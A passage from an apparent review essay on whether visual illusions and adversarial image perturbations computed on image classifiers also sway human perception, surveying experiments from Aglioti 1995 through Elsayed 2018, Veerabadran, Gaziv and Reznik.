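### Whether illusions mislead the hand

An illusion might change what people see without changing what they do. Researchers have tested this mostly with the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disc looks larger among small circles than among large ones. In 1995 Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale asked people to pick up such discs, and reported that the opening between finger and thumb mostly matched the disc's true size. This supported Goodale and David Milner's theory that the brain uses one visual system for conscious seeing and another for guiding movement.

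Later experiments did find an effect on grasping, and defenders of the theory suggested that the hand was avoiding the surrounding circles as if they were obstacles. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, tested this in four laboratories with 144 participants, using methods fixed in advance. They found that the illusion affects grasping and that obstacle avoidance cannot explain it. In 2022 Whitwell, Goodale and Sperandio still wrote that the illusion "minimally affects" the opening of the hand, while *Reexamining the psychophysical evidence for the two visual streams* concludes that such experiments give only moderate support for two separate visual systems.

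The preregistered study is the better evidence that visual illusions can affect how people grasp objects. But the error is a slightly wrong grip on a small disc, which the fingers correct on contact. Someone who makes this kind of illusion can't use it to choose what a person reaches for.

### Differences between viewers

In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 groups around the world and concluded that the Müller-Lyer illusion was much weaker outside Western societies, and almost absent in some. They attributed the difference to how many right-angled buildings and objects people grew up with. Textbooks repeated the finding for decades.

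Amir and Firestone think it is almost certainly false that culture creates the illusion. Guppies, pigeons and horses behave as though they see it too. Nine Indian children blinded by cataracts since early infancy all saw it shortly after surgeons restored their sight. The original data are also weak. Segall's team excluded more than half the participants in some groups, and by their own account the Zulu group would have scored closer to the Western groups if they had kept everyone. One experimenter admitted to an impulse to correct people who gave the unexpected answer. The children, however, only had to say which line was longer, so their answers show that they saw the illusion but not how strong it was. Its strength could still differ between cultures.

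Culture matters more for some other pictures. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* used the Coffer illusion, a drawing in which viewers can find either rectangles or circles. Among participants from the United States and Britain, 97% saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* reports rural-urban differences in several more illusions. These findings are compatible with those of Amir and Firestone, who accept that other aspects of vision may vary between cultures. Experience may determine which shape a person notices first in the Coffer drawing.

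People with similar backgrounds can also see the same picture differently. In February 2015 a photograph of a blue and black dress spread across the internet because some people saw the dress as white and gold. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway surveyed 1,401 people that year; 57% called it blue and black, 30% white and gold, and most of the rest blue and brown. The usual explanation is that the visual system corrects for lighting, as it does in the checker shadow illusion. The photograph gives few clues about the light, so people who take the dress to be in bluish shadow see it as white, and those who assume warm, bright light see it as blue. Nobody designed the photograph to have this effect, and its sender could not have chosen which colours a given viewer would see.

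### Illusions made with neural networks

Some researchers count adversarial images that sway people as a new class of illusion. Neural networks can also produce classic illusions. In *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained one network to draw backgrounds for two identical grey squares. A second network checked that the backgrounds resembled real textures, and a model of human vision estimated how different the squares would look. The researchers could choose which square should look lighter. Ten people judged 100 of the pictures and saw the intended illusion in 69.5% of cases, no difference in 22.8% and the opposite illusion in 7.7%.

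When the team dropped the requirement for realistic backgrounds and optimised only the strength of the illusion, the network kept producing the same picture, a version of a nineteenth-century figure with one grey square on white and the other on black. This suggests the old figure is hard to improve on for this type of illusion, though the network was maximising the effect on a model, not on people.

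Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Deception*, used an image generator to make scenes from text prompts, adjusting the picture at each step so that two identical patches would look different. Fifteen people called the patches different in 64% of cases, compared with 13% for control images. They could answer only "identical" or "different", so the result does not show how large the difference looked to them. A stronger setting produced stronger illusions, but only as estimated by two mathematical models of vision. Neither study tested whether its pictures were stronger than the classic illusions for human viewers.

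*Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (2021) extended the approach to motion. But a network can design an illusion well only if it responds as people do. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed Rotating Snakes to ten models that estimate motion. Only one, whose design imitates the motion pathways of the human brain, produced anything like the rotation people see, and it often got the direction wrong for the red-green version.

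## Images altered to fool machines, shown to people

The researchers who first altered pictures to fool image classifiers assumed that people would be unaffected, and early tests seemed to support this. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an attack that made a classifier misclassify handwritten digits. The researchers showed original or altered digits to 349 people online and asked whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. People read the altered digits about as well as the originals, as long as the changes were not too strong.

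A test like this can only detect a large effect, because someone looking at a clear 4 will answer "4" even if the alteration has made it look slightly more like a 9. Elsayed and colleagues therefore made the task hard enough that a slight influence would cause extra mistakes.

### The 2018 experiment

The team used photographs from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They altered each photograph so that a classifier would label it as the other member of its pair, for example a cat as a dog.

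The researchers computed each perturbation against ten image classifiers at once, to make it more likely to work on people too. They also added a layer that imitates the retina. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so this layer blurred the outer parts of each picture, by an amount based on measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. Without the blur, the attack might have relied on fine detail that people could not see.

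The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, an eighth of the range and eight times the change that developers commonly train robust classifiers to withstand. People could see the change, but the team judged that anyone with enough time would still name the original object. The team kept only pictures that fooled all ten networks. Depending on the type of picture, 57% to 89% of the attacks also worked on two further networks, one of them adversarially trained.

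Thirty-eight people sat 61 centimetres from a screen and looked at a cross in the middle. A photograph then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed at once by ten random high-contrast patterns of 20 milliseconds each. Participants had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Each person did this between 140 and 950 times.

Any clutter on a photograph makes it harder to recognise, so a drop in accuracy would not show that the perturbation had pushed people towards a particular answer. One control was to turn the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This changes the pixels by the same amounts and keeps the same general texture, but the parts of the perturbation no longer line up with the animal. The flipped perturbation fooled the two extra networks in at most 1.5% of cases.

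Another control left out the correct answer, so participants might see an aeroplane but could only press "cat" or "dog". The team had pushed the image towards one of the two animals, using a slightly larger perturbation of 40 steps. If the perturbation only spoiled the picture, people would have no reason to prefer either animal and would choose the targeted one half the time.

They chose it more than half the time in all three groups. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. When the correct answer was available, people made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the clean ones or those with flipped perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues, who republished this experiment with their own later ones, reported a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points between the altered and flipped photographs.

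The influence extended beyond a few susceptible people. Each person's accuracy on photographs with the calculated perturbations was compared with their accuracy on photographs with the flipped ones. There were 91 comparisons, as some participants saw more than one group of pictures. In 61 of them, the person did worse with the calculated perturbations. If these lowered accuracy no more than the flipped ones, we would expect about 45.

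When neither button was correct, quick answers favoured the answer the attacker intended, while slower answers showed no significant preference. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people were more confident when the perturbation had worked. The pattern would also fit an effect on first impressions that fades as people think.

### What a glimpse leaves out

The images were shown only briefly because people given enough time label almost every photograph correctly, which leaves little room for a small influence to show. A glimpse lowers their accuracy even on unaltered pictures, so a small influence can change some of their answers.

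It also limits what the brain can do with the picture. Signals from the eye first pass forward through a series of visual areas, much as a picture passes through the layers of an image classifier. But the visual cortex has many more connections running backwards than forwards. Given time, later areas can send signals back to earlier ones, and the brain can use the whole scene to reinterpret an unclear patch. The random patterns, which psychologists call masks, interrupt this by giving the early areas something new to process. A glimpse of 63 milliseconds is also too short to look at a second part of the picture, since the eyes usually rest on one spot for at least 200 milliseconds.

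Elsayed and colleagues suggest that these extra connections may protect people from adversarial examples. They also consider the possibility that people with plenty of time are just as vulnerable, but that attacks computed on one-way networks don't transfer to them.

A more recent study casts doubt on the idea that a glimpse makes people see as a classifier does. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) showed people photographs for between 8 and 267 milliseconds, each followed by a mask, and gave them 800 milliseconds to choose among eight categories. They blurred many of the photographs or added random noise so that networks would make mistakes too. They then compared which pictures the people and ten networks got wrong, using a score that is 0 if the mistakes overlap only by chance and 1 if they coincide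 completely. The score never exceeded 0.4, the level that earlier studies had found with longer exposures. It should have peaked at some short exposure if a glimpse left people with only a network-like first pass.

Klein and colleagues used blur and random noise, not calculated perturbations, so backward connections may still help people resist an attack. But their result allows a simpler explanation of the 2018 experiment, that a glimpse makes people unsure and so easier to influence. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* found that people label photographs with altered colour, blur or noise more accurately when they take more time.

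The 2018 evidence that people with enough time are not fooled was thin. It was mainly the researchers' own judgement of the pictures and an email survey in which 13 participants looked at one photograph, of a spider that people had often mistaken for a snake at a glimpse. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog test with 50 online participants and no time limit. People usually chose the right animal, but the alterations still caused extra mistakes, with error rates of 13.5% for the altered photographs and 8.9% for those with flipped perturbations.

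Veerabadran and colleagues think some of the 2018 effect may come from obstruction. A perturbation calculated for a particular cat may cover the features that distinguish it from a dog, while the flipped version falls elsewhere. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) lends this some support. When the researchers amplified perturbations and showed them without the photographs, participants recognised the original object among 20 labels far more often than the 5% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this to a "masking effect", which suggests that a perturbation can work partly by covering an object with its own features.

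### Smaller changes and unlimited time

The later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for example of an omelette, and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Because both versions showed the same omelette, the obvious content gave no reason to prefer either, so a faint influence from the perturbation could more easily affect the choice.

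The perturbations were at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. The smallest is less than 1% of the range and a sixteenth of the size used in 2018, but still larger than the change in the famous panda picture, which was less than one step and too small to store in an ordinary image file. The team computed the perturbations against six networks. The team also made the perturbations work when the picture was rotated, shifted or resized, because people at home view their screens from different distances and angles.

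The test had three versions, with about 390 participants in each. In one, both pictures showed, say, the same cat, and the team had pushed one towards "cat" and the other away from it. In another, the team had pushed one picture towards a category it did not show and given the other the same perturbation, flipped from left to right. In the third, they had pushed the two pictures towards different categories, such as "cat" and "truck".

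In all three tests, people's choices shifted in the same direction as the networks'. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, people chose the intended picture 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the test with two cats, and 5 to 7 points more often in each of the others. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation and was reliable even at the smallest, 2 steps. At that size, people chose the intended picture 52% of the time in the test with two different targets. The three larger sizes must have averaged roughly 7 points above chance in that test, since the average over all four was about 6.

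At the smallest size, a network that the team had not used to make the pictures chose the intended one 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was far smaller. Each participant made 96 choices, not counting attention checks, so 24 were at the smallest size if the four sizes came up equally often. Guessing would give 12 of those 24 in the attacker's favour, and the average person made about 12.5.

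Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies and fears that AI will make targeted manipulation of people possible, tried the effect on an audience in a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He showed a pair of pictures altered by 2 steps and asked which looked more like a cat. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the intended picture, a split of 60 to 40. That is much bigger than the effect of 2 to 3 points he reported from the experiments, but he used only one pair, which he had selected, and people in the room could see how others were voting.

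### Whether the content of the perturbation matters

The three versions of the test make up for each other's weaknesses. When both pictures show a cat, people might choose one because the perturbation has sharpened it, rather than because it looks more like a cat. The test with the flipped perturbation controls for the overall strength of the change. But a perturbation can be more noticeable when it lines up with the picture, and a further check confirmed that the altered versions looked more distorted than the flipped ones. The team found that people were not choosing pictures based on how distorted they looked.

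The best evidence comes from the test with two different targets. Participants chose which picture looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and which looked more like a truck in others, and their answers changed with the question. Someone who simply preferred the sharper or stranger picture would have chosen it both times. However, the question makes almost no sense when both pictures show an omelette, and people may interpret it in different ways.

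The team found no sign that a few unusual pictures drove the result, or that people responded more to the more noticeable perturbations. Pictures that swayed a separate network more also tended to sway people more, but the correlation was weak, between 0.13 and 0.29 depending on the test. When people had to label single pictures, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16 steps.

People's responses to altered images may depend partly on edges. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from two kinds of network. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, an idea borrowed from animal vision. Self-attention networks cut the picture into patches and relate every patch to all the others, which is unlike anything in the visual system. Perturbations from both kinds influenced people. But when participants chose between two pictures altered towards the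 same category, one using each kind of network, they picked the one from the self-attention network about 60% to 63% of the time. Its perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely, and people's preferences were weakly related to this difference.

This makes it unlikely that the attack works because the networks are built like the brain. The imitation retina was not essential either. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected it mattered, but the later study detected no strong benefit from it. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in photographs. This is compatible with the large disagreements Reznik and colleagues found between people and robust classifiers because, as they point out, an attack can transfer between two systems that share only part of their processing.

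### Predicting a machine's labels

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can predict how a classifier will label a picture. They collected pictures that other researchers had made to fool classifiers, without human vision in mind. They told participants that a machine had given these pictures surprising labels, and asked them to guess the labels. For every set of pictures, most participants did better than chance. The experiments included 1,800 people in all.

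Dujmović and colleagues calculated how often people actually agreed with the machine, on average:

| Pictures | Choice offered | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange patterns | The machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Strange patterns | The machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Strange patterns | All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static | Which of 8 pictures fits a label | 29% | 12.5% |
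| Altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | The machine's label or a random one | 73% | 50% |
| Computer models of objects with altered surfaces | The machine's label or a random one | 60% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone used the altered digits from the 2015 attack that had seemed to leave people unaffected. People easily read the digits, but when asked which other digit the machine had classified each one as, they guessed slightly better than chance. Both results can be true because people can notice a trace of a 9 in a picture that is plainly a 4.

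The high score for the photographs with a patch may simply be due to participants recognising the target object. The designers of that attack had noted that the patch sometimes looks like a miniature version of the object.

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people were just good at imagining how machines go wrong. They asked another group to give their own labels to the strange patterns, with the question "What is this?" Average agreement was almost the same, at 10% with 48 labels. But Zhou and Firestone doubt that participants really recognised objects in most of the pictures. They add that a classifier may not recognise them either, since it too must choose the best label from a list.

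Dujmović and colleagues think that most of the agreement comes from a few pictures and from educated guesses. For example, one pattern the machine had labelled a chain-link fence looked like one. On 21 of the 48 patterns, people agreed with the machine no more often than chance. When the critics ranked the labels by how many people chose them, the machine's label came ninth or tenth on average. Agreement also depended on which pattern people saw. The original method had produced five patterns for each label, and the critics showed one group the best pattern for each of ten labels and another group the worst. The machine was equally confident about both sets, but people agreed with it far more often than chance on the best patterns and less often than chance on the worst.

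The critics also made new pictures resembling television static, and people matched these to the machine's labels no better than chance. If people and networks see alike, pictures that fool many networks should be the most likely to fool people, so they chose 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. When the three alternative labels also shared some visible feature with the pattern, people chose the machine's label slightly less often than chance.

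The critics have the stronger argument about these strange patterns, because a real resemblance should still be apparent when the wrong answer choices change. A correct guess also doesn't show that anyone was fooled, just as a person can see a dog in a cloud without believing it is a dog.

The Google experiments are less open to this criticism. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the 2018 pictures influenced people, and stress only that the effect was small. The choice of answers still matters in the 2018 experiments, because someone who pressed "dog" may have seen an unconvincing cat with nothing doglike about it. The aeroplane test partly deals with this. In the 2023 tests people chose between pictures, not labels, so they could not reach the intended answer by ruling out unsuitable labels.

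### Seeing or guessing

If participants felt their choices were arbitrary, they may not have seen anything. Elsayed and Mozer argue that the brain can pick up a hint of a cat that is too weak for the person to notice, and cite a large body of research in which such signals guide people's choices. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) defends sensitive tests like forced choice. Adversarial examples seem important because of a strong intuition that machines perceive something in them that people don't. Researchers who only ask people what they see may miss an ability that a forced choice would reveal.

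A forced choice, however, mixes recognition with luck. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that adds a "Cannot tell" button to the ten possible labels, because otherwise a lucky guess about a badly damaged picture would count as recognition. Reznik and colleagues had people mark each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. Neither Google experiment offered anything similar, and at the smallest perturbation size many participants would probably have pressed "Cannot tell".

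That would mean the influence is too weak for people to notice but appears when a test makes them answer. Someone scrolling past a photograph of an omelette has no reason to decide how cat-like it is. The 52% would still not be a fluke, because nearly 400 people took part.

People who have time to look and can say what they see nearly always name the original object. *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2018) reports brain scans of three volunteers, one of them a member of the team, who looked at each picture for two seconds. The classifier AlexNet was more than 99% confident in its wrong labels for the altered photographs. The volunteers recognised the objects, and their visual areas responded similarly to the altered photographs and the originals. With only three people and 40 photographs, the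 study could not have detected a bias of two percentage points, but it would have shown whether the alterations changed what the pictures looked like.

The attacker in the Google experiments chose the direction of the influence, which the maker of a flashing cartoon cannot do. But both experiments recorded only people's immediate choices, so they provide no evidence of a lasting effect. Looking for longer protects people fairly well against naming the wrong animal. It did not remove the bias in choosing between two nearly identical pictures, and since people could not feel that bias, a warning might not help them correct for it.

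Both teams attacked ordinary classifiers. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that pictures made this way fool people only when time is short, but pictures made with adversarially trained networks can mislead people who have extra time.

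## Image changes that make most people report a different object

The altered photographs in the Google experiments shifted people's answers by a few percentage points. Changes computed on adversarially trained networks have a much larger effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used such changes to make people name the wrong animal about nine times in ten. When the researchers chose a target animal in advance, 60% of answers matched it.

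### What adversarial training changes

In ordinary training, a computer shows a network labelled photographs and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Adversarial training adds an attack to every step. The computer first searches for the perturbation that most increases the error on each photograph, within a small budget. It then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered photograph its original label, and attacks the adjusted network again. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that solve

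min over θ of the average over photographs of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where δ is the perturbation, ε the budget and J the error on photograph x with label y.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an invented problem to explain what a network learns this way. Each input contains one strong clue, with a value of +1 or −1, that points to the right label 95% of the time. It also contains many weak clues, for example 10,000, whose values lean towards the right label by only 0.04 on average and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. One weak clue is right about 52% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right more than 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the weak clues.

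An attacker who can move every clue by 0.08 turns the lean of 0.04 into an equal lean the other way, which makes the classifier wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The same attack cannot turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Adversarial training leads to this second classifier, which is somewhat less accurate than the first on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this problem any classifier that is right at least 99% of the time on unaltered inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

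Photographs contain faint statistical patterns spread over many pixels, as well as stronger clues, such as outlines and markings, that people also use. An attacker can fool an ordinary network by disturbing only the faint patterns, but has to change outlines and markings to fool an adversarially trained one. Tsipras and colleagues found that large changes computed to fool adversarially trained networks often made pictures look like the wrong category, while equally large changes computed to fool ordinary networks looked like noise.

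The effect is strong enough that a classifier can be used to generate images. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, repeatedly adjusted an image's pixels to raise the classifier's score for a chosen category. This turned blurry random starting images into recognisable objects, rough sketches into realistic-looking animals, and horses into zebras. The classifiers had not been trained to generate images, and the one that produced the most detailed pictures labelled only 45% of photographs correctly.

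Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. Nearly all arrangements of pixels look like static, and realistic pictures form a thin layer among them. They prove that, for very small changes, a network's gradient points along this layer exactly to the extent that the network ignores changes leading out of it. An attacker who follows such a gradient moves from one realistic picture towards another. They also distinguish weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, so more robustness is not always better. They measured how meaningful the gradients were by comparing them with those of image generators, not by asking people.

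### Nine animals and a fifth of a second

Gaziv and colleagues used photographs from nine groups: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. They computed perturbations on four versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. One experiment pushed each photograph away from its correct label, towards any other. The other pushed it towards each of the eight wrong labels in turn. They tested many perturbation budgets, concentrating on those up to 30.

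They recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen and then nine buttons in random positions. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer. Unlike Elsayed and colleagues, they did not show masking patterns after the picture, so participants' brains could go on processing it. Each session also included simple shapes that an attentive person would always name correctly. The researchers used these to estimate how often people answered at random, which was 4.9% of the time on average, and made a small correction for it.

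When the researchers used the network trained at a budget of 3 to compute image changes with a budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. Changes of the same size computed on the ordinary network had very little effect, and random changes had almost none. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the supplement to the published version of the study, gives error rates of 11.6% on the original photographs and 13.4% with random changes of size 30.

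Someone who could make out nothing would guess wrong eight times in nine, or 89% of the time, so a 90% error rate alone does not show that people saw a different animal. The experiment with chosen targets rules out guessing as the explanation, because at a budget of 30 people picked the intended animal 60% of the time, against 11% for guessing. The ordinary network's changes did not make people more likely to pick the target. This does not contradict Veerabadran and colleagues, because a test with nine answers and a clearly visible animal would miss a bias of two percentage points.

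The researchers also tried blending each photograph with a real picture of the target animal, but this had no effect at budgets up to 30. Changes made with the network trained at a budget of 3 brought the target's share of answers above 10% at a budget of 9, and those made with the network trained at 10 did so at 11. The network trained at a budget of 1 worked much less well. So there seems to be a best amount of adversarial training for this purpose, as the theory of Srinivas and colleagues would suggest.

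The method also worked on pictures from outside the network's usual collection of photographs. At a budget of 30, people chose the target for 51% of pictures of the same animals from other sources, 55% of arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% of images that began as pure random noise. The last figure is less impressive than it seems because the altered noise often did not look convincingly like the target. It contained no other animal, so even a faint resemblance could decide which button people pressed.

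The targets could also be animals new to the network. For each of nine such animals, including koalas, octopuses and zebras, Gaziv and colleagues averaged the network's internal response to 60 pictures. They then altered photographs until the network's response came close to one of these averages. People tended to choose the intended animal, though less often than in the main experiment. When the researchers aimed at two animals at once, such as a primate and a fish, people often divided their answers between the two. Aiming at three at once was much harder.

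People were still less sensitive than the networks. The fairest comparison is with a second network of the same design, which the researchers had trained separately and had not attacked directly. People needed about twice as large a change to make as many errors as this network. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports that the same laboratory has also used image changes to steer the activity of brain cells in monkeys.

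The 60% figure is an average over pictures and people, and some pictures had answers from only two participants, so it can't show whether the changes fail with everyone on a few pictures or with some people on every picture. Gaziv and colleagues leave open which effects all viewers share. They take the 90% figure as a sign that a small change can make most photographs look like some other animal, and the 60% figure as a sign that a small change can't make a photograph look like every other animal.

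### How big a change of 30 is

Each picture has 150,528 values, and the study scales them to between 0 and 1. If every value changes by the same amount a, the ℓ2 norm of the change is a × √150,528, or about 388a. A norm of 30 therefore gives a = 30/388 = 0.077, or about 20 brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

The change does not have to be spread evenly. If only a quarter of the values change, each can move by about 39 levels, and if only a tenth change, each can move by about 62. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit can therefore leave the background alone and concentrate the whole change on a face or an outline.

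An average change of 30 levels per value is at least 15 times as large as the smallest perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues used, which were at most 2 levels. It also exceeds the largest in their side-by-side tests, which were at most 16 levels. But size alone does not explain the difference in effect. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 levels, computed on mostly ordinary networks, and found a much smaller effect on people. The experiments differed in other ways, but the MIT study's test of an ordinary network at exactly the same budget supports the same conclusion.

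The changes that Gaziv and colleagues call "low-norm", those up to 30, can still be visible. They use the term because random changes of this size hardly affect what people call a picture, and because two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. Twenty levels is 8% of the full brightness range, which is easy to see on a smooth surface such as a clear sky. It is also ten times the largest change that the most effective network was trained to withstand. Participants saw only one version of each picture, so they could not compare it with the original.

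### A flaw in vision or a new drawing

The study's title describes the altered pictures as "wormholes", short routes between distant categories. The term suggests a hidden weakness in human vision, in which the picture still shows a dog but the changes make people report a frog. The network may instead have found a way to draw a frog over the dog with small changes, in which case people who answer "frog" are describing the picture correctly.

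If the changes exploit a weakness in human vision, people should see the dog again when they look for longer, learn about the trick or compare the picture with the original, and they should be unable to point to anything frog-like. If the changes amount to a drawing of a frog, people should be able to point to its eyes and legs, and neither more time nor a warning should help much. The method should then also work on a blank or meaningless background, where there is no dog to misperceive.

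Most of the evidence favours the drawing explanation. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with a budget of 20, the share of wrong answers hardly changed between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds. Random noise was the easiest starting point. Santurkar and colleagues openly used the same kind of network to draw pictures, and a viewer who recognises a zebra in one of them has not been fooled. Tsipras and colleagues made large changes, with a budget of 40, to photographs from the same nine groups of animals, and noted that changes of that size could alter what the image actually shows.

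Similar cases occur with much smaller changes. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked the best robust classifier they had trained, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels in photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. In a small test, people no longer gave the original label to about 10% of the altered pictures. The researchers call these pictures "invalid" because the attack changed the right answer, and they conclude that no classifier should score much above 90% on this benchmark. But they also call the pictures evidence of brittleness in human vision, so the paper supports both explanations.

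The best argument that these images expose a weakness in human vision is that the changes are so small. A robust network can make people see one animal as another using changes of a size at which random changes and blends with real photographs have no effect, so people's judgements must depend heavily on a few particular kinds of change. But this is also true of cartoons, where a few strokes can turn a smile into a frown. This sensitivity shows which features people use to recognise things, and any visual system must use some features to recognise anything.

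The MIT experiments cannot settle the question, because participants saw each picture for less than a second and could only press one of nine buttons. Someone who saw a dog with a frog's eyes had to choose one animal or the other. The researchers also did not tell participants how they had changed the pictures, so the study does not show whether a warning helps. A better test would give people unlimited time, ask them to describe the picture in their own words, and then show them the original and ask which parts had changed.

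The drawing explanation makes the discovery less useful to an attacker. Anyone who can alter a photograph by 20 levels per value can usually also replace it, and a dog that people recognise as a frog after a good look is a picture of a frog. The method would matter more if it worked with changes too small to notice. The nearest result in the study is that the best network passed the 10% threshold at a budget of 9, or about 6 levels per value.

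### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Gaziv and colleagues showed that an attacker can use robust networks to find image changes that alter what people report seeing, but they did not show that these networks have the same category boundaries as people. Reznik and colleagues tested this by looking for pictures that two robust networks label differently, since at most one network can agree with a given viewer about each picture.

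The researchers gave each network in a pair a different target, for example "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. An image generator then produced candidate pictures, and a search program kept adjusting the generator's input to find pictures that each network confidently assigned to its own target. The program needed only the networks' outputs, not their gradients. The researchers did several thousand runs with eight categories and selected 1,008 of the resulting pictures to show to people. Each participant chose between the two targets for 168 pictures and said how certain they were of each answer.

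All four networks matched people's answers about as often as expected by chance, while the other viewers' majority answer matched at least 85% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because the two networks in a pair always disagree and every answer matches exactly one of them. But a network that shared people's categories would have scored consistently higher than the others, and none did. In a simulation where the answers came from one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

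Even when all ten viewers of a picture agreed, the networks matched their answer only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. They did just as poorly on answers that people had marked as certain, so unclear pictures do not explain the failure.

The networks did better on pictures designed to get different answers from other networks, matching 64.6% to 72.0% of people's answers. The 17 further networks, which were not used to make the pictures, matched 60.7% to 73.2%, while two people gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. The 17 networks' answers matched one another's no more often than they matched people's. Networks that were more resistant to attack did not match people's answers more often. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise reports that vision models that more closely resemble human vision are not always more resistant to attack.

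The two studies are compatible. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer in a small neighbourhood around each training photograph, but it doesn't directly train the network on pictures further away, such as those Reznik and colleagues used. Reznik and colleagues also searched for pictures on which networks disagreed, whereas Gaziv and colleagues started from ordinary photographs and followed one network's gradient. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite found that when a robust network and an ordinary one disagree about a picture, people tend to agree with the robust one. The four networks Reznik and colleagues used were trained to resist changes limited by the maximum norm, and Gaziv and colleagues had found that such networks gave much weaker control over people than those trained with an ℓ2 budget. Nobody has run the disagreement test on the networks that worked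 best in Gaziv and colleagues' study.

Robust networks can also accept too many pictures as examples of a category. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates the number of independent ways a picture can vary while a network stays at least 90% confident of its label. For tiny pictures with 3,072 values, an ordinary network allowed about 3,060, while photographs of any one category vary in only 10 to 20. The gap was smaller for more robust networks, but still very large for the most robust of the 18 tested. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the 10 to 20 figure, which stands in for human perception, comes from collections of photographs, and people also recognise sketches, cartoons and grainy prints. Even so, an attacker can find very many pictures that a network confidently calls a cat and a person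 would not.

Small image changes can also lead people to choose a different category while a network's answer stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this with human labellers and robust networks in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Attackers who rely on such a network's output to find these changes would miss them.

Networks seem to predict people's answers better in a study of faces. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, used an image generator to make 1,678 faces that a network classified as ambiguous between two emotions, such as anger and fear. Sixty-six people saw each face for 200 milliseconds and chose among six emotions. For nearly 80% of the faces, the two intended emotions together received more than 60%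 of the answers, compared with a third from random guessing. But the generator started from existing face images, which may already have shown one of the emotions, and the researchers did not compare the results with unaltered faces. Retraining the networks on one participant's answers improved predictions of that person's choices by about 3% on average. An attacker with hundreds of answers from one person could tailor pictures to that person, but would gain little.

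An attacker can therefore use a robust network to find promising changes, but cannot rely on the network's confidence to predict which will work. Even in the MIT experiment, two in five answers missed the target at a budget of 30. Using several networks at once should help because some errors are specific to one network, but the results from the 17 further networks suggest that networks also share errors that people do not make. The only sure check is to show the pictures to people. Weaknesses specific to one person would be even harder to find, because nobody can test thousands of pictures on one viewer as a search program does on a network.

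## Images designed to drive chosen brain cells and regions

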